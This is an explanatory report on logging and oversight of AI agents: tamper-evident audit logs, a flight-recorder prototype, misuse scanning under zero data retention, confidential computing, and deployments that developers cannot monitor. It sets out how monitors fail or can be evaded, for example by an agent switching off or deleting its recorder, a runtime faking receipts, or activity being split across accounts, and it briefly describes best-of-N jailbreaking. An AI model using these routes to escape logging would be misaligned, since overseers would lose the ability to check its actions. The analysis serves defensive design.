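In the toy example, the last editor succeeded unless somebody else had kept the number 157. An outside witness keeps that number. The recorder sends its latest hash or root at regular intervals to a party that the log's owner doesn't control, such as an accountant, an insurer or a public register. The witness receives a 64-character code and learns nothing about the firm's clients from it.

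If the law firm sends the accountant a hash every hour, the 11:00 hash covers the payment made at 10:42. After 11:00, nobody can change the payment record without causing a mismatch. Someone could still change it between 10:42 and 11:00, but sending hashes more often shortens that window.

A witness also protects against a firm that keeps two logs. The firm might show its insurer a log in which Marsh approved the payment and show a client a log in which nobody did. Each log would pass every internal check. Signatures wouldn't prevent this, because the firm could sign both versions. The two signatures would be strong evidence against the firm if the insurer and the client compared their logs. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale that runs from none, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, so a firm with two signed logs would get the highest rating.

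As remedies, Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who rely on the log compare the hashes they receive, or that the logger publish each hash where everyone sees the same one. They also stress that a tamper-evident log needs regular auditing. If the firm knows that nobody will check a particular record, it can change that record without being caught, even if the log is cryptographically protected.

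### What each mechanism catches

| Failure | Example at the law firm | What catches it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | £84,000 becomes £48,000 | Hash chain or Merkle tree | A later hash that the editor couldn't replace |
| Deletion | The payment record disappears from the middle of the log | Hash chain or Merkle tree | The same |
| Cut-off tail | Everything after 10:41 disappears | Outside witness | A hash sent after the missing records; regular entries help with the rest |
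| Different versions for different readers | The insurer and the client receive different logs | Published hashes, or readers who compare theirs | At least one honest reader or witness |
| Event never written | A script pays the supplier without using the gateway | No cryptographic mechanism; comparison with the bank statement can | A source that the agent doesn't control |
| False content written | The runtime reports an approval that Marsh never gave | No cryptographic mechanism; asking Marsh or checking Marsh's messages can | An independent account of the same event |

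Cryptography does not detect either of the last two failures, because a recorder hashes whatever it receives. If a payment never reaches the recorder, the records on either side still link correctly, and if the recorder receives false information, the chain preserves it. In both cases the auditor's software would correctly report that the log is intact.

The firm therefore needs a second record of anything important. For payments, someone can easily match the bank's monthly statement against the gateway's log line by line. A payment on the statement but not in the log means something bypassed the gateway or the recorder failed. For internal work, such as an edit to a client memo, the operating system's log may be the only other record.

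### The measured cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. The prototype intercepts each tool call and writes a record with eight fields, which contain much the same information as the sample payment record, plus hashes of the agent's code and tools. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

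The prototype can encrypt the full content of each event and store it separately. The chain then contains only a hash of the content and a few readable details, such as the time and the tool's name. Each event has its own key, so a firm can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. This works only while the firm cooperates, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a subpoena, can read every event in it.

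In the main configuration, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100 events and hashes its root together with the previous batch's result. It then publishes the new 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and check, so that a record exists outside the log.

The researchers tested the recorder on artificial streams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, about 15% of them simultaneous, and ran each test 30 times on one computer. The results for the longest stream were:

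| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| 99th-percentile time per event | 30.7 microseconds | about 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The recorder adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to what a plain log needs. The paper's summary gives the added amounts as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals that include the plain log's share. Events that close a batch are the slow ones, because the recorder has to build the tree and sign a transaction. In a replay of five real traces from a coding agent, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event, but the traces contained only 38 events in total. Even the slowest of these times is trivial compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

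They estimated the blockchain's cost by measuring the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the law firm's five million calls, that is about $115 or $344,000 a year. At 20,000 calls in an eight-hour day, the firm would fill a batch of 100 in about two and a half minutes, so recent records would stay unprotected for roughly that long.

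They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event. Adding the Merkle tree caught those too, but only the blockchain exposed a second version of the log. There were no false alarms. The results match the mathematical predictions, and the researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the test mostly confirms that the code works as designed.

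Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the blockchain against simpler witnesses, and they accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The law firm and its supplier, for example, could name a witness in their contract. A public blockchain makes more sense for agents whose owners have never dealt with each other.

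### Records lost under load

The Flight Recorder protects only the events that reach it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how many records can go missing before any protection applies. Jing's system puts a policy gate and a separate executor between an agent and the operating system, and an auditor reviews a shared ledger. The ledger is a text file, and the software adds a line to it for every decision, execution, receipt and close-out.

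The ledger was complete when actions ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The test also left 12 torn lines. The records were lost without any attack, because processes that don't take turns can write over each other. Nothing in the ledger showed that a record was missing.

Jing fixed this with a lock that lets one process write at a time and makes it wait until the data is on disk. Losses fell to zero with one, two, four and eight writers, in five repetitions each, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. In a separate fault, the software that read the ledger silently skipped any line it couldn't parse. Unless someone counts those lines separately, nobody learns that the ledger is incomplete.

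The law firm's agents start sub-agents that may work in parallel, so this could easily happen there. Hash chains don't solve the problem. If the recorder chains only the lines that survived, the chain still passes every check. If each process extends the chain itself, two of them may build on the same earlier hash, and an auditor will find a break that looks like tampering. The Flight Recorder avoids this by sending all events through a single writer.

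Large ledgers are also slower to search. At 50,000 lines, which the law firm would reach in two and a half days, Jing's system took about 164 milliseconds to find a recent record because it read the file from the beginning. After Jing made it read from the end, the same search took less than one millisecond.

The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher about one implementation, and the loss rates would differ in other software. A buyer can easily repeat the test by sending 10,000 numbered records from eight processes at once and counting how many arrive, then ask the supplier about any that don't.

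### Where the recorder should run

These protections are not enough if the agent can reach the recorder. An agent with permission to change files and stop programs on its own machine could switch off a recorder running there or make it omit certain calls. Even without malicious intent, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the log because it is the largest file. Changing keys would protect the earlier entries from forgery, but it can't restore a deleted file or make the recorder write the next entry.

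Jing's threat model assumes that the agent is the adversary or that an attacker controls it. The agent cannot write to the ledger, the policy gate or the gate's rules. It also cannot write to the stored hashes of the gate and rules, so an auditor can use them to detect a change to either. For the law firm, this means running the gateway and the recorder on another machine, under accounts whose passwords the agent never receives. The gateway should have permission to add records but not to change or delete them. It should also refuse to make payments while the recorder is down, since otherwise anyone who can crash the recorder can spend money without leaving a record.

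This arrangement protects the log from the agent, but the firm still controls both machines. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, recalculating a full year of the firm's hash chain would take about four minutes, so an administrator could alter the £84,000 record and still produce a consistent log. If a client sues over the payment, the firm's own log will be evidence. Even if the partners are honest, the client has no reason to trust a chain that only the firm has held.

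If a firm that deploys an agent has a motive to edit the log, some part of the logging system has to be outside the firm's sole control. The least intrusive option is for the firm to keep the log and send only its hashes to a witness. The witness can then prove that records have changed or disappeared but can't restore them, so the firm should also store an encrypted copy with a provider that won't let the firm delete it before a set date. Write-once storage rules for brokers serve a similar purpose. The firm keeps the decryption key, ideally split between two people, so the provider can't read the clients' secrets.

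An outsider also needs some assurance that the firm didn't route certain payments around the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running, a form of confidential computing, but they haven't built this. Until someone does, the bank statement is the better check.

The witness should be someone who would lose by covering for the firm. The supplier is a good candidate for the negotiation records, because it is the most likely opponent in a dispute and would notice at once if its copy didn't match. An outside accountant or an insurer could do the same for the payments. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that an operator can delay sending a hash while it decides what the log should contain. The contract should therefore set the times for sending hashes, and the witness should query a late one the same day.

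## Detecting misuse when the customer keeps the data

A witness who holds only hashes can prove that nobody has changed the law firm's log, but can't search it for misuse. If a thief stole the firm's credentials and used its account to plan a break-in at a bank, the firm's lawyers would hardly know what to look for. The developer would know, but under zero data retention it keeps no prompts to search. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system in which software searches conversations that the customer keeps and the developer's staff can't open.

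### Harm spread over many requests

Under ZDR, the developer's classifiers can check each request only once. That is enough to catch an explicit request for ransomware. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to Axios a case where it is not enough. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Security engineers ask both questions in their ordinary work, so neither gives reason to suspect an attack unless the two are seen together.

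Stolen credentials cause the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a thief's requests look ordinary individually. They look odd only when compared with the account's usual traffic, for instance when an account that normally checks invoices starts mapping a bank's network. Attackers can also divide an attack between agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

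A developer can detect some patterns of misuse without storing any text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* gives "best-of-N" jailbreaking as one of Anthropic's reasons for retaining data. In this attack, someone rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 does is about 95%. A developer that keeps its classifiers' results can detect the attack by counting the refusals on each account. Counting refusals would not catch the misuse in Houze's example, because the classifier has no reason to refuse either question.

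An agent's runtime resends the conversation at every step, so a check on one request often covers the whole session up to that point, including an earlier instruction to stop. The misuse that such checks miss is mostly spread across sessions or accounts, or split between an agent and sub-agents that receive only part of the task.

To close that gap, the developer's system has to retain some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). But ZDR customers pay for a system that doesn't keep their data. The system might store a summary or a score instead of the full text, but a useful summary of a lawyer's conversation can itself reveal a client's secret.

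### From 30-day retention to customer storage

Anthropic at first resolved the conflict by retaining data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that special rules began to apply on 9 June 2026 to Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, even when a customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and that approved reviewers could read it through a logged process.

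The rule overrode existing ZDR contracts, since customers had to accept retention to use the new models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because it tests models on secret puzzles and would have had to expose them. Banks and other regulated firms generally accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security explains that they would have had to tell their own customers that another company was holding their data, rework contracts and satisfy internal storage rules.

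On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) and promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic also offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. This offer is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's risk report from only weeks earlier, which described retention as "essential". For several months, some of the customers with the most sensitive data could use these models with only the older, request-by-request checks. Competitors had not adopted a similar retention rule, and Anthropic had warned in the same risk report that this could damage its business.

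EFS has begun to reach customers. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version would roll out on 23 November, and two days later Help Net Security described it as a public beta. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but is not yet available to Microsoft customers. The 30-day rule remains, and since 9 November it has also applied to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Enterprise customers can now choose to keep the 30 days of text themselves. Non-enterprise users of these models don't have that choice, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

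OpenAI's progress is harder to establish. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in late November that PSP began rolling out in September (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026). OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, but iXBT doesn't mention one, and it is unclear whether it has appeared. A buyer should ask OpenAI for the paper, because the August preview leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the system.

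### The two designs step by step

Both systems work like ordinary ZDR until the model has answered, but a copy of the exchange then remains available for later scans. Under EFS, that copy goes to the customer's cloud account. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep another copy after the transfer, according to Help Net Security.

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
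|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's own cloud storage, for 30 days | The customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development in August, OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses that option | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
| What reads it | Anthropic's scanning software, which Amazon or Google operates for the models they host | OpenAI's automated systems |
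| Who receives the alert | The customer, with details; Anthropic, without access to the content | The customer, in full; OpenAI, as a category and a severity |
| Who can act | The customer investigates; the announcement doesn't explain when Anthropic would intervene | OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal; the customer investigates |
| How the customer appeals | The announcement includes no procedure | The customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content |

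Each EFS alert is a "Safety Case", a file that the customer's security team can fetch from its storage or load into its usual monitoring software. The file contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open the stored conversations to see what happened. Anthropic's September announcement said flags would go directly to the customer and didn't mention a copy for Anthropic. But in November Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related data. So the law firm should assume that its developer will know when something has gone wrong on the firm's account.

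The customer also has to check which options it has switched on. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in Anthropic's design, and a firm that enables only the storage might wrongly assume that it has ruled out human review by Anthropic. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, since Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and storing 30 days of the law firm's fullest log would cost less than £2 a month at the storage price in the earlier estimate. That figure excludes the cloud provider's charges for reading and moving data.

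Staff time will cost more. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but many customers wanted their own staff to do it. A law firm has good reason to insist on this, since the flagged text may be privileged, but it then needs someone who can recognise a cyberattack in a transcript.

Neither system replaces the firm's own log. EFS would leave the firm with 30 days of prompts and responses, which is roughly what a log at the model interface would contain. It would not record what the gateway sent to the bank. The scanner looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, so it would not flag a £36,000 overpayment to a real supplier.

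According to Metz, the software does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, so an attack could finish before the next scan begins. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much past traffic each scan covers, and an attacker who knew could spread the steps of an attack over a longer period.

A less obvious limit is that if each customer's conversations sit in separate storage under separate keys, software scanning one customer's store can't compare them with another's. Anthropic justified retention by the need to correlate activity across accounts, and OpenAI also cites attackers who coordinate between accounts. Software could still compare alerts or some derived data that leaves each store, but neither company's announcement describes this. An attacker with access to ten companies' accounts may be harder to catch than under the June policy, when Anthropic held all the text.

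### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both designs work best when the customer is the victim. If someone has stolen the law firm's credentials, or the firm's agent has started attacking a supplier's database, the firm wants to know and can check the text it holds. The developer's lack of access then matters little.

If the firm's partners are themselves using the agent to break into an opponent's email, EFS would send the warning to them. They would learn that the scanner had flagged them and could work out which methods gave them away. PSP has the same weakness, since the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI only a summary. Banks, by contrast, generally may not tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction.

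OpenAI can still close an account without reading any of the conversations. It intends to use the category and severity to decide whether to take enforcement action, and Anthropic could presumably do the same with the alert that Turow described. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse. But a developer that closes an account based only on a label can't show the police what happened or tell the opponent which emails the partners read. The partners can decline to share anything, or appeal with a selection of innocent conversations.

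They might also interfere with the evidence before the scanner reaches it. A customer that controls the storage can probably delete a conversation, and one that controls the key can withdraw the key. The two announcements don't explain what happens then. The developer could guard against this with little effort by keeping a hash of each batch of text when it hands the batch over. The scanner could then check the stored text against the hashes and raise an alert if a batch is missing or altered. The developer could also use the hashes during an appeal to check that the customer was sharing the real conversations.

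Both companies limit these systems to eligible business customers, which probably excludes the least sophisticated criminals but wouldn't exclude a respectable company with one dishonest department. That department may be the one that reads the alerts. The law firm could reduce this risk by sending every Safety Case to two people who don't report to each other, one of them outside the team that runs the agent.

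### Hardware that its owner cannot inspect

EFS and PSP support the claim that staff cannot see the data, but not the claim that software cannot see it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* explains that software must decrypt and read encrypted text to scan it for an attack, wherever the text is stored. The claim about staff also has an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under ZDR.

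A customer also can't easily verify the claim about staff. The developer writes the scanning software, and a later version could send back whole conversations instead of just a category and severity. Contracts and access rules forbid this, but the customer can't see whether the developer follows them. Confidential computing offers a technical way to check.

In confidential computing, a processor sets aside a sealed part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts that environment's memory. The machine's owner can start or stop the program inside, but neither the owner's administrators nor the operating system can read the program's data. Remote attestation lets a distant customer find out which program is inside. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the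 signature and compares the hash with the hash of an inspected version. If the two differ, the customer's software sends no data.

Meta has published a fairly detailed design of this kind, Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without Meta being able to read them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
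2. It connects through a relay run by another company, so Meta doesn't learn the phone's network address.
3. It receives the signed hash of the software in the sealed environment and checks it against a list of acceptable versions that a third party holds.
4. If the hash is on the list, the phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the sealed environment have.
5. The model writes its summary inside the environment, sends it back encrypted, and keeps nothing after the session ends.

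Besides hiding an address, the relay helps prevent attacks on individual users. If Meta, or an intruder at Meta, compromised one machine, they couldn't direct a particular person's messages to it, because Meta's systems can't tell which user is connecting.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to check whether it is harmless. Meta promised to publish the program images and some of the source code, and to pay researchers who find flaws. It also acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of trusted execution environments, and that someone with physical access to the machines might do so too. Ordinary maintenance can also expose messages, because engineers need error logs to fix faults and an error log can contain part of a message. Meta therefore filters what may leave the environment.

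Private Processing could not detect the attacks that EFS and PSP are meant to detect. It keeps no data between sessions, and its anonymous credentials prevent anyone from linking suspicious activity to an account. Both properties are excellent for private messages, but a developer that wants to detect a campaign across sessions has to give up some of each.

OpenAI is now testing confidential computing for its own models. On 25 November, Sam Altman announced a small pilot of Private Inference. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI has given no date for a wider release. On 26 November, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how the system works or which customers were testing it.

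In principle, a developer could also put the misuse scanner in a sealed environment. The law firm's key server would release the decryption key only to a scanner with an approved hash. The scanner would read the stored conversations, and the environment's hardware and software would let out only the alert. Software would still have to read the text, but the firm could check which software did so and limit what left the environment.

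Approving the hash would be the difficult part. A developer won't want to publish its scanner, because attackers would study it, so customers would have to rely on an auditor who inspects it in confidence. Attackers' methods change quickly, and every improvement to the scanner would change the hash and require a new approval. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer responsible for this work, lists software updates among the challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part of the system has to trust.

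Trust is complicated because several parties have secrets. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the computing provider. If the law firm uses Claude on Amazon's machines, Anthropic wants to protect the model from the other two, the firm wants to protect its client files from the other two, and Amazon runs the hardware that has to satisfy both.

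### One true alert in 112

Even a scanner that nobody can tamper with will be wrong sometimes, and harmful sessions are so rare that most of its alerts will probably be mistakes. If customers run 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, a scanner that detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. These rates are assumptions, since OpenAI and Anthropic haven't included error rates in their announcements. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% would be a good result, since the call-checking tool Aegis stopped harmless calls at more than ten times that rate.

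- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

So about one alert in 112 is real. A scanner that caught all 100 harmful sessions would barely improve this, because the false alerts would still outnumber the true ones by 100 to one. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts (rounded) | Share of alerts that are true |
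|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Reviewers who could read the flagged sessions would clear most of the false alerts quickly. At ten minutes each, 10,090 sessions would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A developer that receives only the label "cyber, high severity" can't do this review, however many people it hires. Suspending every flagged account would penalize the users behind about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one, while waiting for more evidence could let 90 attacks continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives, beyond the customer's option to share content.

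Alerts without content become more useful when the developer counts them per account. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and five of those accounts produce all the harmful sessions, 20 each. If false alarms occur at random, about 470 innocent accounts will receive two or more alerts, but the chance that any innocent account receives five or more is below 1%. The five harmful accounts will receive about 18 each. A rule that triggers at five alerts would therefore catch all five and almost certainly no innocent accounts.

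In practice, false alarms are not random. A company that tests banks' defences will produce suspicious sessions every day, and a simple count would put it at the top of the list. The developer could ask such customers to register their work in advance. An attacker could also spread sessions over many accounts to keep each one below five. Counting therefore helps most against persistent offenders who use a single account, such as the partners who spy on their opponent's email.

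A single customer's alerts are more manageable. If each of the law firm's 50,000 tasks a year is one session, a 0.1% error rate produces about 50 false alerts a year, or one a week. At the same rate of harm, a true alert would arrive about once every two years. By then, the reviewer will have cleared about a hundred false alerts and may well clear the real one out of habit. The developer couldn't tell, because a customer can report that an alert was false without opening the transcript.

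After a single alert, the developer should only require a prompt explanation from the customer, unless the category of misuse is so dangerous that even a 1% chance of it justifies stopping the account. Repeated alerts could justify removing the agent's riskier tools while the customer investigates. The law firm should make sure its contract states these thresholds, the firm's deadline for replying, and the name of a person at the developer who can restore access, because a mistaken suspension could stop every payment the firm makes.

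## Deployments from which no log returns

Suppose the law firm replaces its rented model with one it has downloaded, so that clients' files never leave its own server. Its agent still checks invoices, negotiates prices and pays suppliers, but the developer now has no account to suspend and receives no alert that something may be wrong. Developers learn just as little about agents on installations without an internet connection and, in at least one documented case, on a classified government network.

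### Why anyone can remove built-in logging

A downloadable model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. A separate program loads the weights and uses them to answer prompts. Any log comes from that program or from the agent runtime around it. If the developer supplies a program that logs every call, the firm running the model can turn off the log, delete the logging code, or load the weights into a program without a logger. It can more easily block the program's internet access so that the log never reaches the developer.

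The developer could try to build a logging requirement into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse every tool call until it receives a receipt from an approved recorder. But the model receives only the text that the runtime sends it, so a modified runtime can send a fake receipt. A digital signature on the receipt wouldn't help much, because the model would need a tool to check it, and the runtime could fake that tool's output too. Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model to make tool calls without a receipt. A licence can prohibit all of this, but the developer would learn of a breach only if someone else reported it.

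A developer has more control if it never hands over readable weights. It could deliver an encrypted model and use remote attestation to release the key only to approved software that includes a logger. This might suit a closed model on a customer's disconnected server. It can't work for a model that people have already downloaded unencrypted, because those copies keep running.

### Four months behind the best closed models

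This matters more because downloadable models are capable. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

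Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two are roughly equal. Either is probably more capable than the law firm needs for checking invoices. To run a model with 400 billion parameters, though, the firm would need a server with several graphics processors, because the model takes up about 400 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter.

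The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, when GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect in June 2026 for two new models. If the cyber gap holds, people will be able to download models with cyber skills similar to those two around the turn of the year, and no developer will be able to impose a retention rule on the downloaded models.

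### Installations without a connection

An air-gapped installation has no connection to the internet. The law firm's agent can't work entirely this way, because it has to pay people. It could write a payment file that a clerk carries to a connected computer and uploads to the bank. The bank would have a record of the payment, but the invoice check and the agent's reasons for paying would stay on the disconnected server.

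If the owner agrees, logs can leave the deployment on a disk or through a cable that carries data in only one direction. Otherwise, the developer hears about a fault only when the owner asks for help.

### Classified networks in 2026

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced on 1 May that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list. It had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had designated it a supply chain risk.

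The resulting lawsuits produced the most detailed account of what a developer can see on such a network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor that produces them can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on use were therefore purely contractual.

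Anthropic had an interest in proving that it had no access, because the department had argued that Anthropic might disable the model during an operation. But the department offered no evidence to rebut Anthropic's account and backed away from its argument in court.

The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects but didn't give it access to the prompts. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department uses it, and Anthropic's only role is to respond to their feedback. These tests show how the model behaves, but they don't record what officials later ask it to do.

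A developer can also learn about a model's use from people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled that its leaders wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Those calls would have told the company only about uses for which officials sought an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the technology's use in an operation, so some news of that use had evidently reached the company. The department treated the question as a sign of hostility, which may discourage other developers from asking.

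The district court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. This fear concerns restrictions Anthropic builds into the model, so it could apply even if Anthropic sees nothing after delivery. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

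OpenAI's arrangement would give the developer a larger role. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a model that runs only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the department, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI expects to be able to verify independently that the department respects the limits, which include bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons.

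However, the contract clauses OpenAI published cover permitted uses, not who reads prompts, where the classifiers' results go or how long anyone keeps a log. Being "in the loop" could mean reading transcripts every day or giving advice on request. OpenAI wrote this account to defend the deal, so it is better evidence of what the company intended than of what happens on the network. OpenAI could end the contract over a violation only if it found out about the violation.

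Google appears to have accepted less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a term that denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The Next Web reported that during the negotiations, Google employees argued in a letter to their chief executive that the company couldn't monitor or limit use on air-gapped networks. Under the deal, the Pentagon reaches Google's models through an interface on such networks, which can answer every request without sending any of them to Google.

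It is least clear who outside the Department of Defense reviews how its officials use these models. Congress is the obvious candidate. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warren, raised the issues of misuse and of telling Congress and the public how the department uses the models.

### What other parties can still trace

If the developer has no record, the evidence has to come from someone else. The table shows what five substitutes for that record would reveal, if everyone cooperated, about the law firm's agent, which now runs on a downloaded model.

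| Substitute | The £84,000 payment | Messages to the supplier's agent | A wrong figure in an internal memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services admit only identified agents | Agent, firm, amount and time | Agent, firm and text | Nothing |
| Compute host checks its customers | Connection to the bank, if the firm rents its server | Connection to the supplier, on the same condition | Nothing |
| Law requires the firm to log | Full record | Full record | Full record |
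| Cleared outsider works on site | Whatever the outsider checks | Whatever the outsider checks | Whatever the outsider checks |
| Inspector opens a sealed recorder | Full record, at the next inspection | Full record, at the next inspection | Full record, if the edit went through the recorder |

The bank could accept payment orders only from registered agents, each with its own key. This works with any model because the bank does the checking, but the bank has to know that an agent is placing the order. If the firm gives its agent J. Marsh's password and lets it use the bank's ordinary website, the bank records a payment by Marsh. Asking Marsh to confirm every payment by phone would help, but Marsh would soon tire of it.

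An identifier also doesn't prove which model runs the agent or whether someone has retrained that model. As Chan and colleagues point out, a service knows only about the outputs relevant to it, so the bank wouldn't know what the agent did with the client files. Services that require identifiers may lose customers to services that don't.

**Checks by compute hosts.** A company that rents out processors can verify who its customers are, how much computing they use and when. If a victim reports an attack from one of its network addresses, the host can look up who was renting the machine and switch it off. This helps when the agent's operator is unknown, but it adds little for the £84,000 payment, because everyone already knows which firm paid.

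The law firm's deployment is also fairly small, since 20,000 calls a day at 1,000 new tokens each come to about 700 tokens a second over an eight-hour day. One well-equipped server can probably handle that, so a host looking for unusually heavy use would miss it. If the firm buys the server, it has no host. A customer with something to hide could also rent through a reseller or in a country where hosts ask fewer questions.

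The law could require the firm itself to keep records, and an honest firm could comply by using the gateway log it should already have. But outsiders rarely notice a missing log before a dispute, and partners who use an agent to break into an opponent's email are unlikely to record it. Courts could penalize a firm for a missing log by assuming that the log would have supported the other side. This gives known firms a reason to comply, but it doesn't affect an operator nobody can identify.

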